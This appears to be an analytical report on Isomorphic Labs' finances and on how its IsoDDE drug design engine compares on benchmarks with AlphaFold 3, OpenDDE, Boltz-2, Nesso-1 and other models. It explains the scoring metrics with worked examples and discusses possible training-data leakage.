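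| 2024 | No figure | No figure | About £72 million (estimate) | 125 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024), and the 2024 headcount comes from Endole. Research spending quadrupled in 2023, while the number of employees rose by two-thirds. Staff costs that year were £20 million, so at least £29 million of the research budget went to other expenses, probably computing and outside laboratories, though Sifted gave no breakdown.

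Isomorphic signed the Lilly and Novartis deals in the last quarter of 2023 and announced them in January. It reported no turnover for 2023, and only about $583,000 of other operating income from the two deals. Under accounting rules, a company generally has to spread an upfront payment over the period of research it pays for, and the research had barely begun. Isomorphic would therefore record the $82.5 million as income over several years. At about $1.27 to the pound, that sum comes to £65 million, which is slightly more than the 2023 loss and enough to pay for about thirteen months of Isomorphic's operations.

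The 2024 loss in the table is an estimate based on the change in the company's net assets, meaning what it owns minus what it owes. Sifted reported that Isomorphic raised £182 million in August 2024 from its immediate parent, a US company owned by Alphabet. That alone would have raised net assets by £182 million, but in Endole's summary they rose by only £110 million, to £123 million. The £72 million difference is roughly what the company lost, assuming the parent put in all the money as share capital and contributed nothing else that year. The true loss could be higher if Isomorphic paid employees partly in shares, because accountants count that pay as a cost but add the same amount back to net assets.

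The accounts also appear to cover only the London company, so they may leave out spending by the Swiss and American offices. Any discount Alphabet gave on computing would make Isomorphic look cheaper to run than it is. The figures are old, too. The 2025 accounts, which were due by 30 September 2026, would be the first to cover a year in which Isomorphic had outside investors. They might also show the first sign of a large milestone payment, if a partner made one that year.

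### Spending compared with the cash raised

The 2024 loss comes to about $91 million. At that rate, the $7.7 billion that Isomorphic has raised since March 2025 would last more than 80 years. The 2024 loss is a poor guide to current spending, however, because the company had grown from 125 employees to over 300 by late 2025. With a staff of 300, it would lose about $220 million a year at the 2024 loss per employee, or about $320 million at the higher 2023 level. The money would then last between 24 and 35 years.

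Investors presumably do not expect to wait that long, so Isomorphic must be planning to spend far more each year than it ever has. Using up $7.7 billion in ten years would take an average of $770 million a year, more than eight times the estimated 2024 loss. A company can increase its spending that quickly, but finding enough good drug projects to fund is harder. These accounts cover only the years when Isomorphic was small.

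The cash strengthens Isomorphic's bargaining position. In 2024, Lilly paid it $45 million, which covered about half a year's losses. By November 2026, the same sum was less than 1% of what Isomorphic had raised in its latest round. It can therefore turn down partners who offer poor terms, or keep a promising drug for itself and pay for the early trials.

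## How the drug design engine performs in benchmark tests

Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, a 27-page technical report released on 10 February 2026, is the main public source on how well the engine performs. Isomorphic's partners and investors have presumably also seen private results. The report gives the engine's scores on benchmarks, which are sets of problems whose answers laboratories have already measured. The benchmarks cover four tasks: placing a small molecule in a protein, fitting an antibody to its target, estimating how strongly a molecule binds, and finding binding pockets.

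### How AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure

Isomorphic compares IsoDDE mainly with AlphaFold 3, whose design is public. AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, meaning it predicts a protein's shape and the position of the molecule bound to it at the same time. Older docking programs often treated the protein as rigid and looked for a position where the molecule would fit, so they could miss the correct one if the protein changed shape around the molecule.

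Suppose a chemist wants to know how a new compound sits in KX1, the invented bowel-disease enzyme. The chemist enters the enzyme's amino acid sequence and the compound's atoms and bonds. The program searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other.

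Next, a neural network estimates how each part of the system relates to every other part. If KX1 has 300 amino acids and the compound has 30 atoms, not counting hydrogen, the network handles 330 units. For each of the 108,900 pairs of units, it stores 128 numbers that represent its current estimate of how the two relate, including how far apart they probably are. The network refines this table through 48 layers, comparing pairs with one another to keep the distances consistent. For example, if unit A is next to B and B is next to C, then A can't be far from C.

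Another part of the network produces the positions of the atoms by diffusion, a technique that many AI image generators also use. The developers shifted the atoms in known structures at random and trained the network to undo the shifts. To make a prediction, the network starts with all the atoms of KX1 and the compound scattered at random, then moves them towards a plausible structure in many small steps, using the table of pairs as a guide. A different random start, or seed, can lead to a different structure, so users normally generate several.

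AlphaFold 3 also estimates how accurate each structure is. One of its confidence scores, ipTM, runs from 0 to 1 and applies to the interface between molecules. Users often pick the structure with the best score. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examined sets of 25 predictions from seven co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3. Choosing by ipTM gave a correct structure 60.4% of the time, only slightly better than the 58.6% from choosing at random. In about three-quarters of cases, a model's 25 structures were either all right or all wrong, so the choice made no difference. High scores were also common among wrong predictions, so a chemist working on a new target may not know whether to trust the model.

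### What Isomorphic has not disclosed

Isomorphic has not disclosed IsoDDE's architecture, training procedure, the contents of its training data or which models make up the engine. The February benchmarks test only the engine's predictions, so they give no direct evidence about the quality of the molecules it generates. By November, Isomorphic was also describing AI agents that work with the models, but it gave no test results for the agents.

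The company says the method has changed a good deal since AlphaFold 3. In an interview for Nature, reproduced in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Jaderberg called the models "profoundly different" from other groups' efforts. Michael Schaarschmidt, Isomorphic's director of machine learning, told Endpoints News that the gains came from many small improvements and some major changes to the architecture. The blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* notes that Isomorphic reported no results for DNA or RNA, which AlphaFold 3 can handle. It also speculates that IsoDDE may no longer use standard diffusion.

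### Small molecules in unfamiliar proteins

A model can do well on a familiar kind of protein by remembering similar examples. *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, to test for this. It contains 2,600 high-resolution structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, all made public after the training cut-off of the four models tested, including AlphaFold 3. The researchers scored each structure by how similar its pocket, and the way the molecule sat in it, were to the training data. The models did much worse on the least similar structures.

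The benchmark measures error mainly by root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). A researcher lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each of the molecule's *n* atoms is from its true position. If those distances are d₁, d₂ and so on, then:

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n]

If four atoms are off by 1, 1, 1 and 3 ångströms, the RMSD is √(12 ÷ 4), or 1.7 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are usually about 1.5 ångströms apart. A prediction counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms and it reproduces most of the contacts between the molecule and the protein.

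For structures with similarity scores of 0 to 20 out of 100, IsoDDE was correct 50% of the time and AlphaFold 3 23.3%, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Isomorphic's claim to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy is based on this group. The group is small, and *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) could use only 83 structures from it, containing 90 small molecules. With 90 molecules, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap between the two models.

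One structure in this group involves NKG2D, a protein on the surface of immune cells. A small molecule binds where two copies of the protein meet, in a pocket that is hidden when the molecule is absent, so a program that kept the protein rigid would miss it. Isomorphic Labs reported that IsoDDE predicted the structure correctly and AlphaFold 3 did not.

The improvement is smaller on more ordinary problems. On FoldBench, a broader benchmark, IsoDDE placed 76% of small molecules correctly, compared with 65% for AlphaFold 3. The unfamiliar structures probably matter more to Isomorphic's business because its partners' targets are so hard. But IsoDDE still got half of those structures wrong, and a chemist would need a way to tell which predictions were correct.

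### Antibodies and their targets

An antibody is a large protein that binds its target, the antigen, with several flexible loops. These loops vary greatly between antibodies, so evolutionary data provides fewer clues about which parts touch. Isomorphic tested IsoDDE on 334 antibody–antigen pairs with little resemblance to known examples.

The usual measure of success is DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the average of three numbers:

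DockQ = [f + 1 ÷ (1 + (i ÷ 1.5)²) + 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ 8.5)²)] ÷ 3

Here *f* is the share of the real contacts that the prediction reproduces, *i* is the RMSD of the atoms at the interface, and *L* is the RMSD of the whole smaller partner after aligning the larger one. A prediction with 80% of the contacts, an interface RMSD of 0.75 ångströms and a smaller-partner RMSD of 4.25 ångströms scores 0.8. Researchers generally call a prediction acceptable if it scores above 0.23 and high-quality if it scores above 0.8.

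IsoDDE produced a high-quality structure for 39% of the 334 pairs, compared with 17% for AlphaFold 3 and 2% for the open-source model Boltz-2. The company advertises this as a 2.3-fold improvement over AlphaFold 3. The advantage is narrower on CDR-H3, the antibody's most variable loop, where IsoDDE got the backbone to within 2 ångströms in 70% of cases and AlphaFold 3 did so in 58%. On FoldBench's antibody problems, which require only an acceptable structure, IsoDDE scored 76% and AlphaFold 3 scored 48%. IsoDDE's relative lead is therefore largest when the structure must be high-quality. Designers need high-quality structures because one that is only roughly right may not show which amino acid to change.

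More computing power raised the scores further. With 1,000 seeds for each pair, IsoDDE reached 59% on the high-quality measure, Clinical Laboratory International reported. In real use, such a gain depends on picking a good structure out of a thousand without knowing the correct one. Aureka AI Research's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) illustrates how much accuracy a model can lose at this step. On a set of recent antibody structures, its OpenDDE model's top-ranked prediction was acceptable 66.4% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the best prediction it generated.

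The antibody results bear mainly on Isomorphic's planned expansion into biologics and on the Johnson & Johnson partnership.

### How strongly a molecule binds

A correct structure shows where a molecule sits but not how strongly it binds. The first hit against KX1 and the improved compound might occupy almost the same position in the pocket, even though the improved compound binds 2,000 times more strongly.

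Binding strength is difficult to predict because it is very sensitive to small differences in energy. If *K* is the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the protein, the free energy of binding is:

ΔG = RT ln K

*R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, a tenfold change in strength corresponds to only 1.4 kilocalories per mole, and the 2,000-fold improvement in the KX1 compound corresponds to 4.5 kilocalories per mole. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted strength about fivefold.

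Free-energy perturbation (FEP) calculates these differences from physics. To compare compounds A and B, a computer simulates gradually transforming A into B, once in the protein's pocket and once in water. Suppose the change takes 2.0 kilocalories per mole in water but only 0.6 in the pocket. The difference of 1.4 means that B binds about ten times as strongly as A. The method requires a good structure of the protein, careful setup by an expert and many hours on a graphics processor for each prediction, according to Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) in *STORM*.

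Machine learning can estimate binding strength much faster than physics-based methods. The developers of Boltz-2 added an extra network to a co-folding model and trained it on past measurements of binding strength. Isomorphic Labs has not explained how IsoDDE makes its estimates, but says the engine needs no experimental structure and takes a fraction of the time and cost of physics-based methods.

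The company reported its results as Pearson correlations. For measured values *x* and predicted values *y*, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation between predictions and measurements equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, and it is close to 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Chemists calculate it from the logarithms of the concentrations, and a lower concentration means stronger binding. The invented predictions below have a correlation of 0.85.

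| Compound | Measured concentration (nanomolar) | Predicted concentration (nanomolar) | True rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | 1,000 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,600 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 320 | 130 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 100 | 400 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 32 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 10 | 50 | 1 | 2 |

The predictions put 12 of the 15 possible pairs of compounds in the right order. A chemist with time to make two compounds would choose E and F, which are the two that actually bind most strongly. With time for only one, the chemist would choose E and miss F, which binds three times as strongly. A good correlation also doesn't mean the predicted concentrations are accurate. If all six predictions were ten times too high, *r* would still be 0.85.

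For a large set of compounds whose measured and predicted strengths follow bell curves with correlation r, the expected share of pairs that the predictions rank correctly is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π. The table applies this formula to the correlations that Clinical Laboratory International reported.

| Benchmark | IsoDDE's correlation | Comparison | Pairs IsoDDE would order correctly | Pairs the other method would order correctly |
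|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEP+ 4 | 0.85 | 0.78 (FEP+) | 82% | 78% |
| OpenFE | 0.73 | 0.72 (FEP+) | 76% | 76% |
| CASP16 | 0.75 | 0.65 (next best method) | 77% | 73% |

FEP+ is a commercial FEP program from the software company Schrödinger. IsoDDE did somewhat better than FEP+ on one benchmark, and on the other the two differed by 0.01, which is too small to matter. Ramy Farid, Schrödinger's chief executive, told Endpoints News that Isomorphic had given too little detail about the physics comparison, which "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". His objection is reasonable, even though his company sells FEP+, because FEP results depend on how well someone sets up the simulation.

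In CASP16, the 2024 round of a long-running contest, entrants submitted predictions before they could see the answers. Isomorphic published its score more than a year later, so its test was probably not blind in the same way.

The speed may be worth more than the extra accuracy. Suppose a team ranks 100 designs whose binding strengths have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, then makes only the top one. Raising the correlation from 0.78 to 0.85 would make the chosen compound bind about 1.5 times as strongly on average. Ranking 10,000 designs instead of 100, with the correlation held at 0.85, would make it bind about 14 times as strongly. This assumes that the model stays as accurate on the new designs, which is optimistic, because the top of a very long list tends to collect molecules whose binding strength the model overestimates through unfamiliar kinds of error.

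### Finding pockets

In the pocket test, the model receives only a protein's amino acid sequence and has to rank the amino acids by how likely they are to touch a drug-like molecule. Suppose 20 of KX1's 300 amino acids line a pocket and a model flags 25, of which 15 are right. Its precision is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%, and its recall is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. Flagging more amino acids usually raises recall and lowers precision. The benchmark score is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing on KX1 scores about 0.07.

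IsoDDE scored 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the widely used free program P2Rank. Isomorphic Labs' *Our Tech* web page puts the advantage at 1.4 times, slightly less than the ratio of those figures. The company may have rounded down or changed the numbers in a later version of the technical report, which *OriDynamics* (2026) cites.

Both programs did far worse on cryptic pockets, which open only when a molecule binds. IsoDDE scored 0.17 and P2Rank scored 0.10. At a score of 0.17, roughly five out of six amino acids that IsoDDE flags would be wrong on average, so chemists could not rely on it to find most cryptic pockets. This result is less impressive than the company's main example suggests.

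That example is cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. For 15 years, researchers thought drugs could target it mainly through the pocket where thalidomide binds. Dippon and colleagues then found a hidden pocket elsewhere on the protein in laboratory experiments published in 2026. Isomorphic Labs reported that IsoDDE located both pockets from the protein's sequence alone. Given the molecules, it placed lenalidomide, a relative of thalidomide, in the known pocket with an RMSD of 0.12 ångströms, and SB-405483 in the new pocket with an RMSD of 0.33 ångströms.

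The lenalidomide result is not very informative, because structures of that drug in cereblon have been public since 2014. The new pocket is a much better test, but Isomorphic chose the example after the discovery and has not said how many other proteins it tried. A successful prediction made before the experiment would have been much stronger evidence.

### Better methods or better data

IsoDDE's lead could come from a better design, from data that other groups lack, or from test answers in its training data. In the last case, the scores would overstate how well it works. Extra data would improve the engine itself, but the advantage might not last if rivals could license or produce similar data. A better design would be harder to copy while it stayed secret.

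Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, told Endpoints News that it is "very easy" for test answers to leak into the training data of models of this kind. Isomorphic had not described how it separated its training data from its test data. Leakage can happen without dishonesty, for example if the training set contains a close chemical relative of a test compound, measured on the same protein. The model could then do well without having learned much that applies elsewhere.

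Runs N' Poses doesn't entirely rule this out, because it sorts structures by their similarity to AlphaFold 3's training data, according to a review of the benchmark on PREreview. A structure that was unfamiliar to AlphaFold 3 may have had a close match in IsoDDE's data. Suppose the hardest group has 90 molecules and IsoDDE placed 45 of them correctly. If private data contained near matches for 20 of those 45, and IsoDDE would have placed only five of the 20 without them, its score would fall from 50% to 33%, which is still above AlphaFold 3's 23% but less than double it.

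The affinity results are more vulnerable to this problem. Pandit and colleagues built a model called STORM that uses no three-dimensional structures and instead learns from 1.7 million past measurements how similar molecules tend to bind to different proteins. On OpenFE, FEP+ 4 and CASP16, the three affinity benchmarks Isomorphic used, STORM's correlations were comparable with those of Boltz-2. A model can therefore do fairly well on these tests by drawing on old measurements, without working out how a molecule fits. STORM's results show that the choice of data could matter a great deal, but not that old measurements are enough to reach IsoDDE's scores.

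IsoDDE had the highest reported scores on several of the benchmarks. Pandit and colleagues left it out of their comparison because Isomorphic had disclosed the cut-off date for its training data but not what the data contained. A cut-off date prevents a model from learning from later publications, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the developers also used unpublished measurements from a drug company.

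Drug companies hold many unpublished protein structures, and some scientists suspect that these contributed to the engine's results. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, wrote that Isomorphic had made "extensive efforts" to work with industry and possibly gain access to such structures, so outsiders could not tell how much they had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and leads the company Boltz, doubted that private data had been essential. His team was seeing large gains from public data alone.

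Isomorphic's comments leave the question open. Schaarschmidt told Nature that the company uses public data, synthetic data and sources that it tries to license. Jaderberg said that other versions of IsoDDE, including some for work with partners, use different data from the version in the technical report. This makes it less likely that partners' private data produced the published scores, but Jaderberg did not say that the published version used only public data. Isomorphic could settle the matter most simply by training a version on the same data as AlphaFold 3 and publishing its scores.

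### A model that outsiders cannot run

Independent researchers discovered AlphaFold 3's weakness on unfamiliar structures by running the model themselves. They can't do the same with IsoDDE because Isomorphic offers neither the code nor a service for submitting problems. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* calls the results compelling but says that third parties can't verify them. Outsiders can't check whether IsoDDE's confidence scores are more reliable than those of the models that Broster and colleagues studied, or find the kinds of protein on which it fails.

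Several scientists were nevertheless impressed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was most struck by its predictions for molecules very different from the training data. He inferred that the company must have done "something pretty novel", but said that outsiders knew nothing of the details. James Fraser, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that the results had seemed far beyond those of other groups. Corso, despite leading a competitor, was also impressed.

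The scientists who praised the results are well informed and have no obvious reason to flatter Isomorphic, which makes the results hard to dismiss as marketing. But they were judging the same company report as everyone else, so their praise depends on its accuracy.

Jaderberg told Nature that Isomorphic had no plans to reveal its "secret sauce", which he described as a mixture of computing power, data and algorithms. He hoped the report would "galvanize" other groups. Secrecy makes commercial sense for a company that earns money by designing better molecules than its competitors, and other AI drug companies also keep their best models private. But investors who want to check the technology have to rely on whatever access Isomorphic gives them.

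The published tests also used problems that researchers had already solved. In a real project, the team doesn't know the answer and keeps changing the molecule in ways nobody has tried. The benchmarks also provide little information about several properties that could stop the KX1 compound from becoming a drug, such as how quickly the liver breaks it down or whether it harms the heart. Isomorphic Labs says the engine predicts a molecule's properties before scientists decide what to make, but the February benchmarks did not test those predictions.

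Isomorphic could answer some of these doubts without revealing its methods. Laboratories could send it the sequences of proteins whose structures they had solved but not yet published, along with the molecules bound to them. The company would return its predictions before the laboratories released the structures. CASP works in much the same way, and a strong result there would be more convincing than another set of scores the company calculated itself.

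## Whether rival and open models can match it

IsoDDE's benchmark scores are most valuable to Isomorphic while no other model can match them. A drug company that can get equally good predictions from a free model has less reason to pay for Isomorphic's. Investors who pay a high price for the company are therefore assuming that it will keep its technical lead, or regain it whenever rivals catch up.

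### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed ahead

AlphaFold 3 is the obvious precedent. Fortune (2024) called it a major leap in performance when DeepMind and Isomorphic released it on 8 May 2024. By October, the San Francisco start-up Chai Discovery had described a similar model, Chai-1. MIT researchers followed in November with Boltz-1. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* presented it as the first open-source model with "AlphaFold3-level accuracy" that companies could use freely, which would put AlphaFold 3's lead at about six months.

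Later tests suggest that AlphaFold 3's lead lasted longer. Aureka AI Research, which developed the open model OpenDDE, collected 164 antibody structures too recent for older models to have trained on. Boltz-1's predictions were acceptable in 25.0% of cases and Chai-1's in 16.7%. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, a later paper from the South Korean university KAIST, reports that AlphaFold 3 scored 47.7% on almost the same set. The two groups ran their models somewhat differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

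Among the open models that KAIST tested, ByteDance's Protenix-v1, released in February 2026, came close to AlphaFold 3 with 45.9%. ESMFold2, from June 2026, did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, with 48.7%. On the least familiar small molecules, ESMFold2 placed 25 of 90 correctly, compared with AlphaFold 3's 26. Open models seem to have taken about two years to catch up on these harder problems, although a model outside KAIST's test may have done so sooner.

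Those groups also had a detailed published description of AlphaFold 3 to work from, but rivals have to figure out for themselves how to match IsoDDE's results.

### OpenDDE's claim to have caught up

Aureka released OpenDDE in July 2026, five months after Isomorphic's technical report. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* describes the model's co-folding accuracy as "IsoDDE-level". Anyone can download OpenDDE and use it commercially.

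OpenDDE has 655 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Its design follows AlphaFold 3's, but its table of pairs stores 384 numbers per pair instead of 128. For the invented enzyme KX1 and its compound, the table would grow from about 14 million numbers to 42 million. This change roughly triples the number of parameters in that part of the network, which then takes about nine times as much computation to run. OpenDDE also splits each amino acid into its backbone and side chain before placing the atoms, and its training rewards surfaces that fit together without gaps or clashes.

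The developers trained it on public data, both experimental structures and predictions from earlier models. In the last full stage of training, 40% of the examples came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, and 13% from a database of antibody structures. Most of the rest were predictions. The developers left out experimental structures released after September 2021 so they could test it on newer ones.

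Training took about 414,000 hours of graphics-processor time, mostly on 400 processors over six weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $830,000, or less than 0.02% of Isomorphic's November round. Salaries, failed experiments and five weeks of data preparation would add to that, but a well-funded start-up or a drug company could easily afford the total.

On the 164 recent antibody structures, OpenDDE's top-ranked prediction was acceptable 66.4% of the time, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2, the next best model. KAIST's researchers later repeated the test on 162 of the structures and got 58.9% for OpenDDE. It was still the best of the four models they tested, but its lead over ESMFold2 fell from 15 percentage points to 10.

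OpenDDE compares less favourably with IsoDDE. IsoDDE has no published score on the new antibody set, so the best common test is FoldBench. OpenDDE scored 70.0% on FoldBench's antibodies when its developers tested it and 59.4% when KAIST did, while Isomorphic reported 76% for IsoDDE. The six-point gap between the two developers' own figures amounts to about ten structures and could be chance. The 17-point gap between KAIST's figure and Isomorphic's would be much harder to attribute to chance.

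The developers also plotted several models' antibody scores against the computing power used to train them. The scores rose with scale, but more slowly as the models grew. In their comparison, OpenDDE came closest to the level reported for IsoDDE but did not reach it.

### Good predictions that the model fails to choose

OpenDDE's success rate on the recent antibodies would rise from about 66% to 80.1% if it always selected the best structure it generated. In about 14% of cases, it generates an acceptable structure but selects an unacceptable one, and in about 20% it generates no acceptable structure.

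A model's best prediction improves quickly as it makes more attempts. With hundreds of random starts, OpenDDE produced at least one successful structure for nearly 90% of the recent antibodies, up from about 67% with a single start. Some of this gain comes just from having more tries. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 25 attempts would include at least one success 93% of the time, even though most attempts would fail.

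More attempts helped much less when OpenDDE's own ranking was used to pick the prediction. The share of top-ranked predictions that were high-quality rose only from about 35% to 38%. A rival could therefore gain a lot by ranking structures better, without improving how it generates them. Isomorphic could too, but outsiders don't know how well IsoDDE already ranks its predictions.

### The wider gap on small molecules

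Most of Isomorphic's announced partnerships are for small molecules, where OpenDDE is a weak competitor. Its developers concentrated on proteins that bind to other proteins. They found little connection between a model's performance on that task and its performance at placing small molecules, and they do not claim that OpenDDE is optimised for docking, screening large collections of compounds or ranking them by affinity.

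The table gives the percentage of correct or acceptable predictions in KAIST's tests. The last row gives Isomorphic's reported figures for IsoDDE, which come from separate runs.

| Model | Recent antibodies | FoldBench antibodies | FoldBench small molecules | Least familiar small molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.7 | 52.4 | 61.2 | 28.9 |
| Protenix-v1 | 45.9 | 47.6 | 62.7 | 21.1 |
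| ESMFold2 | 48.7 | 52.4 | 64.3 | 27.8 |
| OpenDDE | 58.9 | 59.4 | 55.3 | 15.6 |
| Best SoupFold combination | 64.4 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 28.9 |
| IsoDDE (company figures) | Not tested | 76 | 76 | 50 |

OpenDDE placed 14 of the 90 least familiar molecules correctly, about half as many as AlphaFold 3. Tripling the size of the table of pairs wasn't enough to improve these predictions, though a training mix with more small molecules might have helped.

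SoupFold, KAIST's method for combining the models, translates the tables of pairs from all four into a common form, averages them and passes the result to one model, which produces the structure. This raised OpenDDE's score on the FoldBench antibodies by almost nine points without retraining any of the four. On the least familiar small molecules, however, the best combination only equalled AlphaFold 3. The open models seem to share a weakness there that averaging does not remove.

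The exact gap is uncertain because AlphaFold 3's score on the least familiar molecules differed between test runs. It was 23.3% in the runs reported with IsoDDE's results and 28.9% in KAIST's. IsoDDE's reported 50% is far above both, so the difference is unlikely to matter much. If that 50% holds up, IsoDDE still had a large lead on this task in September 2026, seven months after its announcement.

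### Predicting binding strength with Boltz-2 and Nesso-1

Rivals are closer on binding affinity. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model*, Boltz-2, released in 2025, has a larger and more varied training dataset than Boltz-1, including simulations of molecules in motion. Users can also guide it with their own experimental results. LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API* puts the affinity training data at about 5 million measurements.

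*Nesso-1*, by Shenoy, Errington and colleagues, describes a faster open model from Valence Labs, a research group within the AI drug company Recursion. Boltz-2 works out the position of every atom before it estimates affinity. Nesso-1 skips that step and uses only approximate distances between the compound's atoms and the protein's amino acids. A prediction takes about one second on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 seconds for Boltz-2 and 6 to 12 hours for some physics-based simulations.

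Despite the shortcut, Nesso-1 was more accurate than Boltz-2 on the three public benchmarks that Isomorphic used to test affinity prediction. IsoDDE's reported scores were the highest on all three. But Shenoy and colleagues warn against giving the rankings much weight, because the test compounds closely resemble molecules in public training data. Training Nesso-1 for longer raised its scores on these benchmarks but made it much worse on harder problems. IsoDDE's lead may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar chemistry.

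All the models scored lower on harder tests. One was OpenBind, a set of 494 compounds designed to block an enzyme from enterovirus A71. Nesso-1 ranked them better than the other AI models did, but only modestly better than a simple ranking by weight, which assumes that heavier molecules bind more strongly. Valence also tested Nesso-1 on 25 sets of Recursion's unpublished laboratory measurements, each typically covering several hundred compounds. Nesso-1 beat Boltz-2 on average, although the results varied widely and no method did well on every set.

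These measurements give Nesso-1 some laboratory support, but they came from existing compounds, so they don't show that chemists who used its predictions would find better ones. Isomorphic has not published IsoDDE's results on OpenBind. Publishing them would be a fairly simple way to show that IsoDDE's lead in predicting affinity extends beyond the easier benchmarks.

Nesso-1 is another example of catching up. It borrows much of its design from TerraBind, a closed model described in February 2026. Valence reproduced TerraBind's reported accuracy within months, using public data and none of TerraBind's private components. But TerraBind's developers had published their method, so this is better evidence of how quickly others can copy a known design than of how long they would take to match a secret one.

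### Models that propose new molecules

Several rivals have had their models' designs tested in a laboratory. Boltz, the company that grew out of the MIT work, released BoltzGen in late 2025 to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. LabCritics reports a hit rate of about 66% on nine new targets, with at most 15 designs tested for each, which probably means that BoltzGen produced at least one binder for six of the nine.

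Boltz released two more products on 16 June 2026, according to CBIRT's *Boltz Launches BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1, and a New API* (2026). BoltzProt-1 designs proteins, and LabCritics reports that its hit rate for nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, is about three times BoltzGen's. BoltzMol-1 looks for small molecules. Boltz has published laboratory tests of the model's choices against ten targets, including ion channels and kinases (the family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block), but finding hits is an early step in drug development.

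Buntz (2026), in *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*, tried the small-molecule service by instructing Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, in plain English. The agent installed the software, estimated the cost and ranked a handful of compounds against a well-known cancer target. The job took about three and a half minutes and cost about 10 cents. However, the recommended filters had removed several of the most drug-like compounds before the model scored them, which a user with little knowledge of chemistry could easily have missed.

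At the quoted price of 2.5 cents per molecule, screening a million compounds would cost $25,000. That is cheap for a drug company, but Boltz no longer gives everything away. Its chief executive, Gabriele Corso, distinguished the company's open models from its "proprietary work" in the summary of a June seminar, GAIL's *AI for Science* (2026). If other open groups also start keeping their best models private, Isomorphic's partners will have fewer free alternatives, although they could still pay for a competitor's model.

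Chai Discovery focuses on antibodies. In June 2025 it reported that a newer model, Chai-2, had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with laboratories testing up to 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs bound, and half of the targets had at least one binder. If every design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would produce at least one binder for 97% of targets, so the successes must have been concentrated on some targets. Even so, Chai has tested its designs on many more targets than a typical drug company works on at once, which makes it a serious competitor for Isomorphic's planned work on biologics.

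OpenAI, one of Chai's backers, is also a direct competitor. Dina noted that it released a life sciences model called GPT-Rosalind in 2026. The name suggests a language model, which would probably compete more with the agents Isomorphic runs on top of IsoDDE than with the engine's structure predictions. In Buntz's experiment, a general agent used a specialist model that another company had built. OpenAI could take the same approach, and it would not need its own version of IsoDDE if it could connect its model to a good enough alternative.

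### Whether Isomorphic can stay ahead

Corso told Scientific American that IsoDDE was "a new baseline to match" and that others could then pass it. OpenDDE's antibody results, achieved within five months of Isomorphic's report, support him. Its developers used no private structures and no experimental structures released after September 2021. Anyone building a model for practical use could add almost five years of newer public structures. Aureka also plans a version of OpenDDE with more than a billion parameters.

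Isomorphic credits its methods, computing power and data for IsoDDE's performance. The small-molecule results support its claim to have different methods better than the antibody results do. If IsoDDE were just a larger AlphaFold 3, OpenDDE's extra size might have brought it closer to IsoDDE on unfamiliar molecules, but it did worse. Private data could also explain this pattern, and a drug company with a large private collection could train an open model on it. Nesso-1's speed makes such retraining cheaper. Novartis or Lilly might eventually get much of what it now buys from Isomorphic this way, at least for targets where it already has many measurements.

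Computing power looks like a weaker barrier. Isomorphic can outspend Aureka many times over, but OpenDDE cost little to train, and its developers' own comparison suggests that further increases in scale bring smaller improvements. If that continues, each improvement will cost the leader more, while followers will be able to achieve most of the same gains for little money. A new kind of model or training data could change this, and Isomorphic has more money than most of its rivals to look for one.

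Isomorphic Labs also has newer versions of IsoDDE than the one it published. It described the February results as a "subset" of the engine's abilities and said that its drug designers used them every day. Jaderberg said then that other versions were already in use, and in November the company said it would keep improving the engine. OpenDDE's developers were therefore trying to match a model that Isomorphic may already have replaced. The company's private lead is plausibly larger than its public one, but it has released no newer scores to show by how much.

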